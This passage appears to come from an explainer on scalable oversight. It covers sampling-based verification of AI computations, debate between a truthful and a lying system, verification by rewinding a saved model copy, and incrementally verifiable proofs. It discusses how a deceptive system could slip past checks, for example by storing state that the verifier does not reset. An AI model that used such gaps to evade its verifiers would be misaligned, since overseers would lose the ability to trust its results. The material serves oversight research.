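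If ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 entries, and a record with more than 1% wrong answers passes at most 13.4% of the time. Checking 459 entries reduces this to 1%. Li and colleagues use the same sampling argument, with equal weights on all the answers. They note that an ε-robust computation has sensitivity at most on the order of 1/ε, because equal weights already solve the hitting problem.

Unequal weights can be considerably better. In the three-level tree with 66 of 99 subclaims true at each split, a liar needs wrong answers on at least 4,913 of the 970,299 leaves. A uniformly random check finds a wrong answer about once in 198 attempts. Li and colleagues' Bob finds one about once in 59, because he looks only at subclaims that support Alice's conclusion. Their Alice also has to give only 297 truth values per run. Chen and colleagues' system has to work through the whole computation, but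 that computation can have any structure as long as it is robust, and nobody needs to find a stable way of splitting it.

The judge's own mistakes cause the same difficulty as before. If the judge errs on 1% of checks, an honest system would fail at least one of 200 checks 87% of the time. The earlier threshold calculation applies with s = 1/ε, so the judge's error rate must be below ε/(1 + ε). For example, if a computation tolerates 10% wrong answers (ε = 0.1), the judge can err up to about 9% of the time.

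*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with a saved copy of the AI system, so cryptography isn't essential either. The verifier restores the copy before every question, so no answer can depend on the other questions, much as in Irving's proposal to reset a copy of Bob. The number of questions for the judge is again on the order of 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and the guarantee holds even against a system with unlimited computing power. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

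Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that consult a handwritten-digit classifier, like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The largest test involved 2²⁶ calls to the classifier, about 67 million. Across all sizes, the verifier needed a median of about 76 calls and accepted a false result with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. With uniform sampling, so few checks can be that reliable only if about 30% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false result. These test computations were therefore probably much more robust than most real tasks. The verifier saved time only in computations with more than about seven million calls, although it saved calls to the classifier in much smaller ones.

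Both methods require the verifier to interact with the AI system. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) instead construct a written proof that the system can extend as its work continues. The verifier still asks the judge a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, and keeps a private key that hides which answers it will check. They prove that some secrecy or randomness is unavoidable if the public setup information is short. A verifier whose checks anyone can predict must ask a number of questions proportional to the total number in the computation, even if the computation is only a majority vote.

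The other construction doesn't need robustness. The source of the answers signs each one digitally, and the proof shows that the computation used only signed answers. Anyone can then check the result without consulting the judge again, even if the result depends on every answer. This works well for a database that can sign millions of entries automatically. A human judge would have to answer every query in the computation and sign each answer, which is the work that debate is meant to avoid. The signature would also be valid even if the answer were wrong.
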